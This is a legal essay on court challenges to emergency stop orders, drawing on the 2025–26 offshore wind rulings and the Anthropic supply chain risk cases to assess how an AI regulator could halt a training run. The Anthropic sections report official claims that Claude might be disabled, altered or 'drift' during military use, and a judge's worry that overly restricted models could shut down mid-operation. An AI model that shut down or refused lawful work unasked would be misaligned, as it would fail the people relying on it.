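When a company challenges a summary stop order in court, the agency must show that Congress gave it the power to issue the order, that it followed the required procedure and that it had sound reasons. Most of these duties come from the APA. A target can sue under the APA unless Congress has created another way to challenge the order, as it did for bank orders. An order that satisfies the Due Process Clause can still fail under the APA. In January and February 2026, four federal judges blocked stop-work orders against five offshore wind farms on APA grounds, without deciding whether the Constitution entitled the developers to a hearing.

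### The offshore wind orders

The orders came from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the part of the Interior Department that leases federal waters for energy projects. On 22 August 2025 it told Revolution Wind, a company building 65 turbines off Rhode Island, to stop work at sea. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*, the project was a $5 billion investment and 80 per cent complete, and the company said it was losing $2 million a day.

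In BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025), a short letter, the acting director wrote that the halt would give time to address concerns about national security and interference with other uses of the sea. The concerns had arisen in a review that President Trump ordered in January. The acting director did not explain them, accuse the company of any violation, or give an end date for the review. He told the company it had 60 days to appeal within the department.

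It sued on 4 September instead. Judge Royce Lamberth, of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held a hearing on 22 September and blocked the order that day. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes him as calling the order "the height of arbitrary and capricious actions". He said BOEM had pointed to no factual findings that connected the project with the agency's concerns or showed that those concerns were serious enough to stop work immediately. The government did not appeal.

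On 22 December BOEM sent nearly identical orders to all five wind farms then under construction off the East Coast, including Revolution Wind, with slightly more explanation this time. In BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025) to Empire Wind, off New York, the acting director suspended work for 90 days and said he might extend the suspension. He cited new classified information from the Defense Department and invited the company to discuss ways of reducing the threat. Publicly, the Interior Department said that moving blades and reflective towers create radar "clutter", which can hide real targets and generate false ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge orders restart of New York offshore wind project targeted by Trump*.

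### Did Congress authorise the order?

Section 558(b) of the APA allows an agency to issue an order only within the powers Congress has delegated to it, and judges now decide for themselves how far those powers extend. For 40 years, under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially on technical matters. If Congress has left a decision to the agency's discretion, the judge checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned sensibly.

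Congress can give an AI regulator room for judgement, but it has to say so in the statute. Suppose a statute let the regulator halt any training run that "the Director determines to present an imminent danger". A court would decide what "imminent" means and then give the Director some latitude in applying it to a particular model. If the statute only required the regulator to promote safe AI, a court would probably find no power to halt anything.

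The major questions doctrine makes it even harder for an agency to rely on an old or general law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In 2021, the Court had allowed landlords to resume evictions during the pandemic because the health agency had based its ban on a 1944 statute about measures such as fumigation and pest control. Emergency laws are not exempt, and in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) the Court held that a statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on that result, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

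The developer would argue that even an order stopping one training run for a few weeks raises a major question. On this argument, the size of the claimed power matters more than its first use, since an agency that can halt this run under a general product-safety law can halt any run in the country. I expect many judges would find this persuasive. A statute that expressly authorises training halts would avoid the argument.

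No judge in the wind cases ruled on whether BOEM had the authority to issue the stop orders. In August BOEM relied on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which requires the Interior Department to ensure, among other things, that offshore activities protect national security. In December it relied on a regulation about suspensions. The developers argued that the orders exceeded the Act, the regulations and their leases. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out that a ruling on that authority would also matter to offshore oil and gas companies.

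### Final agency action

Under the APA, a company can normally sue only over "final agency action". For an action to be final under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the action must determine someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences.

The leading case on orders to individuals is *Sackett v. EPA* (2012). In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Michael and Chantell Sackett that they had illegally filled wetlands on their building lot near Priest Lake, Idaho, and ordered them to restore the land. They denied that the Clean Water Act covered the lot and asked for a hearing, which the agency refused. According to the government, they risked fines of up to $75,000 a day, half for breaching the Act and half for disobeying the order. The agency argued that they could not challenge the order in court until it sued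 them. All nine justices ruled that they could challenge it immediately, because the order already imposed legal duties and the Sacketts could not make the agency sue while their potential fines grew.

An AI regulator's continuing investigation is a weak reason to call its temporary halt tentative when the developer has to obey now. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit treated a 90-day pause of an EPA methane rule as final, although the EPA was still reconsidering the rule. A letter opening an investigation or a notice of charges is different. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that an agency's complaint was not final because it only started a proceeding in which the company could defend itself.

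An agency also cannot use its own appeal process to keep a company out of court while the order remains in force. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), an agency rule can require an internal appeal before an APA suit only if the agency suspends its decision during the appeal. Congress can impose a stricter requirement by statute. BOEM had said only that Revolution Wind "may appeal", so the company could sue before Judge Lamberth without appealing first.

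### Warning and a chance to comply

Section 558(c) of the APA protects anyone who holds a federal licence. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul the licence, it must normally do two things:

- give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action
- give the holder an opportunity to show that it complies with all lawful requirements, or to start complying

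The agency can skip both steps "in cases of willfulness" or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". These exceptions closely resemble the NRC's two grounds for an immediately effective order. The exceptions remove only the duty to give this early warning. The agency still needs statutory authority and reasons, and the Constitution may still require a hearing.

The APA defines a licence broadly, as all or part of any permit, certificate, approval or "other form of permission". Section 558(c) would therefore cover an AI developer required by statute to get approval before training, but probably not one who could train without approval. If agencies could invoke the public-interest exception just by naming it, the rule could have little effect. A careful regulator would explain in the order why the danger could not wait for a warning. That would be hard to explain if the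 developer could have removed the danger within an hour by disconnecting the model from a tool.

Agencies must also follow their own regulations, a principle the Supreme Court applied to an immigration board in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) describes how wind developers used this principle, citing a notice requirement in BOEM's regulations and the terms of their leases, and complaining that BOEM had given them no chance to correct the problem. According to a news report republished by Saving Seafood (2026), Judge Carl Nichols faulted the government in the Empire Wind case for not even responding to the claim that it had violated proper procedure. Similarly, Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful* reports that a judge halted the Defense Department's freeze on wind projects because the department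 had probably missed the deadlines for reviewing how they would affect the military.

Section 555(e) also requires an agency that denies a written request to notify the requester promptly and, usually, to state its grounds briefly. A developer halted by an order should therefore ask in writing to resume, since a refusal without reasons would give it another claim.

### Reasons that fit the order

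Under section 706 of the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) requires the agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

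*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) also requires a court to judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers supply later. This is difficult for a regulator that acts within hours. The order can be short, but the actual reasons must be in the file when the official signs it.

Greenberg Traurig's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders For Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) and Troutman Pepper Locke describe how the December wind orders failed this review. The judges gave their reasons orally, so the table is based on lawyers' and news accounts.

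| Wind farm | Share built | Order blocked | Judge | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 87% | 12 January 2026 | Lamberth, Washington, D.C. | BOEM waited a month to act and did not adequately explain the risk or how a halt would reduce it |
| Empire Wind | 60% | 15 January | Nichols, Washington, D.C. | The government did not answer key arguments, and the developer faced irreparable harm |
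| Coastal Virginia | Almost 70% | 16 January | Walker, Norfolk | The order was too broad, and the risks came from operating turbines, not from building them |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 95% | 27 January | Murphy, Boston | BOEM gave no reasonable explanation for stopping construction |
| Sunrise Wind | About 45% | 2 February | Lamberth, Washington, D.C. | The same as for Revolution Wind and the other projects |

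The most damaging problem was that the order halted construction, even though radar interference comes from turbines that are already standing and turning. BOEM let 44 of Vineyard Wind's 62 turbines keep producing electricity while it stopped work on the rest. Judge Brian Murphy called this "irrational", and WBUR (2026) quotes him as saying that the government "failed to provide a reasonable explanation for why it had to stop construction". An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it halted training of a model's next version because it feared public misuse, but left an equally capable model on sale.

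Several judges also noticed that the Defense Department had briefed BOEM about a month before the orders. Lamberth had read the classified report himself and suggested that the concerns were less serious than the government claimed. Judge Jamar Walker found inconsistencies between the secret and public parts of the evidence in the Virginia case. (Whether a company has a constitutional right to see such evidence is a separate problem.)

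The orders also gave almost no detail about individual projects. WVTF (2026) reports Walker's finding that the order did not explain how construction of the Virginia wind farm specifically threatened national security. Five projects in different waters and at different stages had received practically the same letter. BOEM's letter to Empire Wind referred to the "particularized harm posed by this project" but gave no details specific to the project. Several judges also remarked that the government was unwilling to discuss how developers might reduce the interference, even though BOEM had invited that discussion in the Empire Wind letter.

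The developers' earlier approvals weakened BOEM's case. BOEM and the Defense Department had spent years reviewing the projects' effects on security and had agreed on measures to limit those effects. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its mind, but must give a fuller explanation if its new findings contradict the old ones or if people have relied on its earlier position. An AI developer that trained a model under a safety plan the regulator approved in March could cite this rule against a halt in June, and the regulator would need to explain what it had learned since the approval.

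A political instruction cannot replace an agency's own explanation. In January 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to stop approving new wind projects, and several did so immediately. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) set aside that freeze on 8 December, finding it arbitrary and contrary to law (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit*, 2026). Officials' public statements can also weaken an agency's case. According to Greenberg Traurig, Lamberth mentioned interviews in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum objected to offshore wind for reasons unrelated to security, such as its cost. But Troutman Pepper Locke notes that many of the rulings explicitly did not rest on hostility to the industry.

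These were preliminary rulings by trial courts on unusually thin explanations, and they bind no other court, so they don't show that judges will readily overrule a safety regulator. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks a detailed analysis of each site might have changed the result. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast of what an AI model will be able to do after another month of training is such a prediction. A regulator that explained its test results, its forecast and why a narrower order would not work would be in a much stronger position than BOEM was.

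### Getting the order lifted while the case runs

A lawsuit does not suspend an agency's order. The target has to ask the court for early relief, and there are two common ways to do so. Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency action. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets it grant a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the order. Revolution Wind asked for both in September 2025, and the court granted them.

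The test for an injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The company must show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardship favours it
- an injunction is in the public interest

*Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case, sets a very similar test for a stay. The judge considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the stay, whether the stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most, and a possibility of success or harm is not enough. The last two merge when the government opposes the stay, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

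*Winter* shows that a good legal argument may not be enough for a developer to win an injunction. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law, because the military's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm. A regulator with credible evidence that a training run might lead to mass deaths could defeat an injunction in the same way, even if the developer had found a real flaw in the order.

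The government argued in the wind cases that national security should override nearly everything else. The argument failed because the judges doubted that the danger was as serious as the government said.

The parties also disputed whether the developers' harm was irreparable. Courts often refuse to treat lost money as irreparable harm because a company may be able to recover it later, and the government argued that the developers could sue for breach of their federal leases. An AI developer training in a private data centre would have no such contract, and the APA does not allow claims for money damages, so it could more easily argue that its losses were unrecoverable. Some courts still require more, such as a threat to the survival of the business.

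The wind developers produced detailed sworn evidence. Dominion Energy, which was building the Virginia project, said it was losing $5 million a day. Over 90 days it would lose $450 million, about 4 per cent of the project's roughly $11 billion cost, which is serious but unlikely to end the project. The developers therefore also described the further effects of delay. Empire Wind depended on two specialised ships that would be unavailable for years if it missed its schedule. Its owner, Equinor, warned that it could lose the $4 billion already invested, plus $850 million in fees for ending contracts and $355 million for dismantling and storing equipment, gCaptain reports. An AI developer's equivalent evidence might be a chip contract that expires on a fixed date.

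The judges seem to have thought that a delay in construction would cost the government little. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Department of the Interior* (Walker, 2026), Walker granted the injunction on condition that Dominion post a $100 bond. Such a bond is the usual protection for an opponent who may later turn out to have been right.

The ruling on a preliminary injunction often decides the practical outcome. Syracuse Law Review's *Empire Wind Back on Track* recounts that Equinor told the court Empire Wind faced "likely termination" unless work resumed by 16 January. Nichols granted the injunction on 15 January. Climate Litigation Database's *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum* (2026) shows that the company did not file its arguments for a final judgment until 12 May, seven weeks after the 90-day order would have expired. If Nichols had refused the injunction,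 a final victory might have come too late to save the project.

Conversely, if a judge stays the halt when a training run has three weeks left, the developer will probably finish the model long before anyone decides whether the halt was lawful. The regulator should therefore prepare for the first hearing as though it were the only one.

An injunction against one order does not protect a company from a different one. The government let the last deadline for appealing the five rulings pass in April 2026, according to Ocean Energy Resources' *5 OWFs move ahead after Trump admin misses appeal deadline* (2026). In October it instead asked the court to send Revolution Wind's construction and operations plan back to the agency for further review, according to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. By then the company had finished building the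 wind farm and started delivering power. DiGangi's *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sought to revoke other offshore wind permits too. This approach is slower than a stop-work order, but the dispute reaches a judge before the company loses its approval.

### Fines that grow while the target waits

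In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to frighten companies out of testing a law had the same effect as barring them from court. Minnesota had cut railroad fares to two cents a mile in 1907 and threatened railway staff who charged more with up to five years in prison. The Court allowed the railroads' shareholders to sue the state's attorney general, Edward Young, to stop him from enforcing the rates.

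The Supreme Court was more tolerant during the Second World War, in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus had sold beef above the legal maximum price. Congress had given sellers 60 days to file a protest with the price administrator. They could then seek review in a special court, which could not suspend a price while it considered the case. Yakus never protested, so the judge at his criminal trial would not let him argue that the price regulation was invalid. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had been free to use the special procedure and the country urgently needed to control inflation. Justice Rutledge objected that Congress should not be able to require a court to convict someone while forbidding it to consider whether the rule was valid.

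An AI statute could copy the wartime procedure, but it would have to do so explicitly. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant in a civil enforcement case can normally dispute the agency's reading of the law unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

*General Electric v. Jackson* (2010) is the closest modern case on accumulating fines. The EPA can order a company to clean up hazardous waste, and the company cannot challenge the order until the agency goes to court. If the company refuses, it risks large daily fines and damages of up to three times the clean-up cost. General Electric argued that this forced companies to obey unlawful orders. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because a judge could penalise only a company that had refused wilfully and without sufficient cause, and could choose to impose no fine. The company also argued that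 the orders hurt its share price and raised its borrowing costs, but the court held that these indirect losses were not a deprivation of property.

That reasoning does not apply well to a training halt. The hazardous-waste law allows some delay, because a company with a good-faith objection can refuse to comply and wait for the EPA to sue. An AI regulator needs the developer to stop within hours. A defence for good-faith refusal would therefore weaken the order, but very large fines without that defence would invite a challenge under *Ex parte Young*. Quick access to a judge largely solves the problem, because a developer can then pause training, avoid fines and still contest the order within days.

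### Who may impose the fine

The Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits the power of agencies to impose fines themselves. After a hearing before one of its own judges, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, had misled investors, and it fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court held six to three that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury because the SEC's claim closely resembled a common-law fraud claim and sought money to punish him.

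*Jarkesy* poses little threat to the stop order itself, because judges have traditionally ordered people to stop harmful conduct without a jury, and a stop order takes no money. It is less certain that the agency can fine someone for disobeying the order without a jury. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces under duties unknown to the common law. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Axalta Coating Systems v. FAA* (2025) to let the FAA fine a company over a shipment of hazardous material. A fine for continuing a training run after an order to stop looks more like these cases, while a fine for lying to the regulator about test results looks more like *Jarkesy*.

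Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about fines that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed on phone companies for mishandling customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's $57 million fine because the FCC had decided everything before a jury could be involved. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's fine, and the D.C. Circuit upheld Sprint's and T-Mobile's. Both courts reasoned that a company could have refused to pay and demanded a jury when the Justice Department sued to collect. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the AT&T and Verizon decisions. Congress can avoid this dispute in an AI statute by requiring the regulator to sue for fines in federal district court, where a jury is available.

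### Challenges to the agency itself

A developer may also argue that the regulator's structure is unconstitutional, for example because the president cannot remove its judges easily enough. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), a maker of police body cameras raised such a claim after the Federal Trade Commission challenged its purchase of a rival. The agency said the company had to finish the administrative case first. The Supreme Court held that the company could go straight to a district court, because a later appeal cannot undo the injury of having to appear before an illegitimate decision-maker.

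*Axon* concerned statutes that did not expressly forbid such suits, but Congress can forbid them. The Fifth Circuit held in *Burgess v. Whang* (2025) that the banking law's ban on injunctions bars district courts from hearing even structural claims while an FDIC case continues.

A developer that gets into court early may still be unable to resume training. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an unlawful limit on the president's power to remove an official does not automatically invalidate the official's actions, and that the challenger must show the limit caused it harm. Appeals courts have since disagreed about early relief. The Tenth Circuit refused to stop a product-safety case on this ground in *Leachco v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2024), whereas the Fifth Circuit upheld injunctions against labour-board proceedings in *Space Exploration Technologies v.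 NLRB* (2025). Even an injunction like the Fifth Circuit's blocks the agency's hearing, so it would be of limited use to a developer that wants a quick hearing in order to restart its run.

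## Does a national security claim remove the right to notice?

A national security claim does not by itself let the government skip notice. Since 2001, federal appeals courts have generally required officials to show why warning a particular target would cause harm. In 2026 two courts considered what notice the government owed the AI developer Anthropic before labelling it a security risk. A judge in California found no reason for the government to hurry, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a closely related order and held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

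### The rule from the terrorism cases

In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), two Iranian opposition groups challenged the Secretary of State's decision to designate them as a single foreign terrorist organisation. The label froze their money in US banks and made it a crime to support them. The D.C. Circuit held that before making the designation final, the Secretary should have:

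- told the groups that she was considering it
- given them the unclassified evidence she intended to use
- let them reply, at least in writing

The Secretary could postpone notice and the groups' chance to reply only by showing a "particularized need", which meant explaining how earlier notice would damage security or foreign policy in that case. The court did not require a live hearing or the disclosure of classified evidence. It also left the designation in force while the Secretary gave the groups their chance to reply. A regulator that wrongly skips notice may therefore keep its order for a time, although other courts have set such orders aside.

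*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) shows when the government can delay notice. In 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of an Oregon charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that a warning would have let the charity move its money. But that danger ended once the freeze took effect, so the court held that the Treasury violated due process by giving the charity only one of its three reasons over the following months. The charity still lost on this point because the court found that fuller notice would not have changed the result.

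*Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is closer to a training halt. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace where the Navy trained. The committee, a government body that reviews foreign purchases, ordered it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had argued its case to the committee, but nobody had told it what the evidence was. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, even though the order came from the president and concerned national security.

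The same court restated the rule on 18 August 2026 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. Garcia (2026), writing for three judges, ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. Without first showing Hesai the evidence, the Defense Secretary had put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which disqualified it from certain federal contracts, grants and loans. His lawyers argued that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to a foreign government by moving assets or concealing who owned them.

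The judges asked why notice would have had that effect on Hesai, whose shares trade publicly and which had already been on the list for months. The Secretary had no specific answer. Garcia contrasted this with a 1988 decision that let officials close a foreign mission without a prior hearing because international relations were changing too quickly to wait. An AI regulator likewise could not postpone notice by saying that developers in general might copy their model weights abroad. It would need evidence about the particular developer, such as evidence that an employee had begun to arrange a transfer.

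### When the evidence is secret

Under these cases, an agency can rely on classified evidence without giving it to the company, and a judge can read it privately, as Lamberth did in the wind-farm cases. But the agency must still disclose the unclassified part of its file. In *Al Haramain*, the Ninth Circuit went further and faulted the Treasury for not considering whether to reduce the unfairness by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the material.

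Suppose a regulator halts a training run because a checkpoint gave dangerously good answers in a classified test about pathogens. The questions and answers may have to stay secret. The regulator could still tell the developer which checkpoint it tested, on what date, with which safety filters switched on, and how the score compared with the limit. That would probably be enough for the developer to notice if the regulator had tested the wrong file. If the dispute were about a particular answer, an engineer with clearance would need to see it.

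### Three actions against Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

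Anthropic refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the three actions that followed:

- On 27 February President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Defense Department.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.
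- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of title 10, a law on buying sensitive military technology.

Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March. She first had to find a protected interest. The government said there was none, because Anthropic could still sell to private customers. Lin found a loss of liberty because the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation, which alone is usually not enough, and had also taken away its right to compete for federal work. She did not need to decide whether the company also had a property interest in its contracts.

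Lin then found "no evidence of exigency whatsoever" to justify the department acting before it heard from the company. The department had used Claude on the disputed terms for over a year. During that time it had also awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and it planned to take six months to remove the software. Hegseth himself had set the only deadline. His two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

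The order against contractors had even less support. When Lin asked about it in court, the government's lawyer agreed that no law he knew of authorised it and said that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". She asked why Hegseth had announced it, and the lawyer said he didn't know.

### What notice would have corrected

Hegseth based the formal designation on a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led many of the negotiations with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift" as the company fed it new data.

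Anthropic first saw this memorandum when the government filed it in court. The government's brief was due on 17 March and Anthropic's reply on 20 March. In that reply, Anthropic's head of public sector swore that Claude ran inside closed government systems where the company could not access, alter or shut it down, that a deployed model did not change on its own, and that the department tested each new version Anthropic supplied before using it. Michael had until the morning of 24 March to respond but did not dispute these statements. The government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change a deployed model without permission.

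The exchange that Lin said should have happened before the designation therefore took about a week. That figure is useful to an AI regulator because training disputes will often involve similar facts. An official may misunderstand what a test measured or which systems a model can reach, and the developer's engineers can usually explain the mistake within days.

Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, in a final judgment on most of the company's claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It still argued only that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press,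 and that new versions might contain hidden flaws.

Lin answered that the department decided when to install a new version, so a concern about future versions was not urgent. Relying on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, she held that the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence first. Secrecy could not excuse the omission, because the government had by then filed its entire record publicly. She also rejected the government's argument that Anthropic's growing revenue disproved any harm to the company's reputation, because the growth came after her March order had blocked the government's actions.

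She accepted that section 3252 will often permit a designation without prior notice, for example when the target is a foreign company with no constitutional rights or when the government shows a real emergency. Neither example applied to a US company that did a lot of business with the federal government.

### The second designation

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. One cited section 3252, and the other relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but an agency head who finds an urgent national security need may delay those steps. Hegseth relied on that exception. Challenges under the Act go to the D.C. Circuit, and Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company has 60 days from the notice to file one.

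On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

The same judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. On 19 March the department had sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting evidence. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision.

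Katsas rejected the statutory notice argument because of that later exchange. Even if Hegseth had been wrong to claim urgency, he wrote, the error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier one would have helped. Katsas also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the department to hear the company after excluding it.

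The ruling on harmless error has some merit. A court usually has to guess what a company would have said if given notice, but here the judges could see what Anthropic said and how the department answered. However, Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was "final", and an official who has publicly committed himself is less likely to change his mind than one who is still deciding. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Loudermill*, where it valued a hearing held while the official still had a choice. If a failed objection afterwards always makes the missing notice harmless, an agency can repair its mistake by rejecting the objection.

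The ruling is also in some tension with *Hesai*. Five weeks earlier, different judges of the same court refused to call missing notice harmless, even though Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. One can reconcile the two decisions by noting that Hesai had no chance to answer the evidence before the agency's decision became final, whereas Anthropic later received a reply to its objections. But a regulator would take a risk by treating the Anthropic ruling as permission to skip notice whenever it plans to reconsider later.

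Anthropic also waited 91 days after receiving the letter for Hegseth's final answer, about as long as the longest delay the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. In that case a grand jury had already examined the charge, but here nobody outside the government had checked Michael's memorandum before the exclusion took effect.

Judge Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise "manipulate" it. The majority held that a company can manipulate its product with good intentions. Henderson thought the neighbouring words limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. On her reading, the department had no power to exclude Anthropic under the Act, however much notice it gave.

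On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic again argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the exclusion remained in force.

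### Why the two courts disagreed

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. This table compares the formal designation Lin set aside with the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
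| Company's chance to answer the evidence | None before the lawsuit | After the exclusion, from 19 March |
| Need to act before hearing the company | Not shown | Accepted |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The two statutes define supply chain risk differently, so Anthropic could be one under one law and not the other. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the wording of a statute cannot determine how much notice the Constitution requires. In the 2001 terrorism case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Secretary of State had followed the statute but still violated due process.

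Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed partly because they had different records. Lin also had to judge the two social media posts, which offered Anthropic no procedure and went far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion under the 2018 Act and the exchange that ended in June.

The courts disagreed about urgency, however, on much the same facts. Both knew that the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Lin thought this showed there was time for notice, but the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the department had to move quickly anyway. Removing software from many military systems is slow, so one could argue that an urgent removal has to start early. This is not a very strong defence of the majority, because the department could have begun planning the removal while it waited 30 days for Anthropic's reply.

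Lin and Katsas also disagreed about new versions of Claude. Lin thought the department could test each version and decline to install it. Katsas answered that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new model through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. That danger is serious, but it is a clearer reason to replace Claude than to do so without first hearing from Anthropic.

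The underlying dispute is over how far judges should trust the executive. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but she tested its reasons against the evidence and concluded that it had punished Anthropic for its speech. The majority in Washington found that the department had acted because of a contract term. In its view, the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

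Each approach has its critics. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the later ruling leaves contractors less certain of what might count as a risk.

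### A lost customer and a halted run

In both cases the government was acting largely as a customer. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government may generally choose its suppliers, and Anthropic agreed that the department could simply stop using Claude. So the company had to base its claim on the official label and its exclusion from future work. It could still train its models and sell them to others. The government's lawyer told Lin that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

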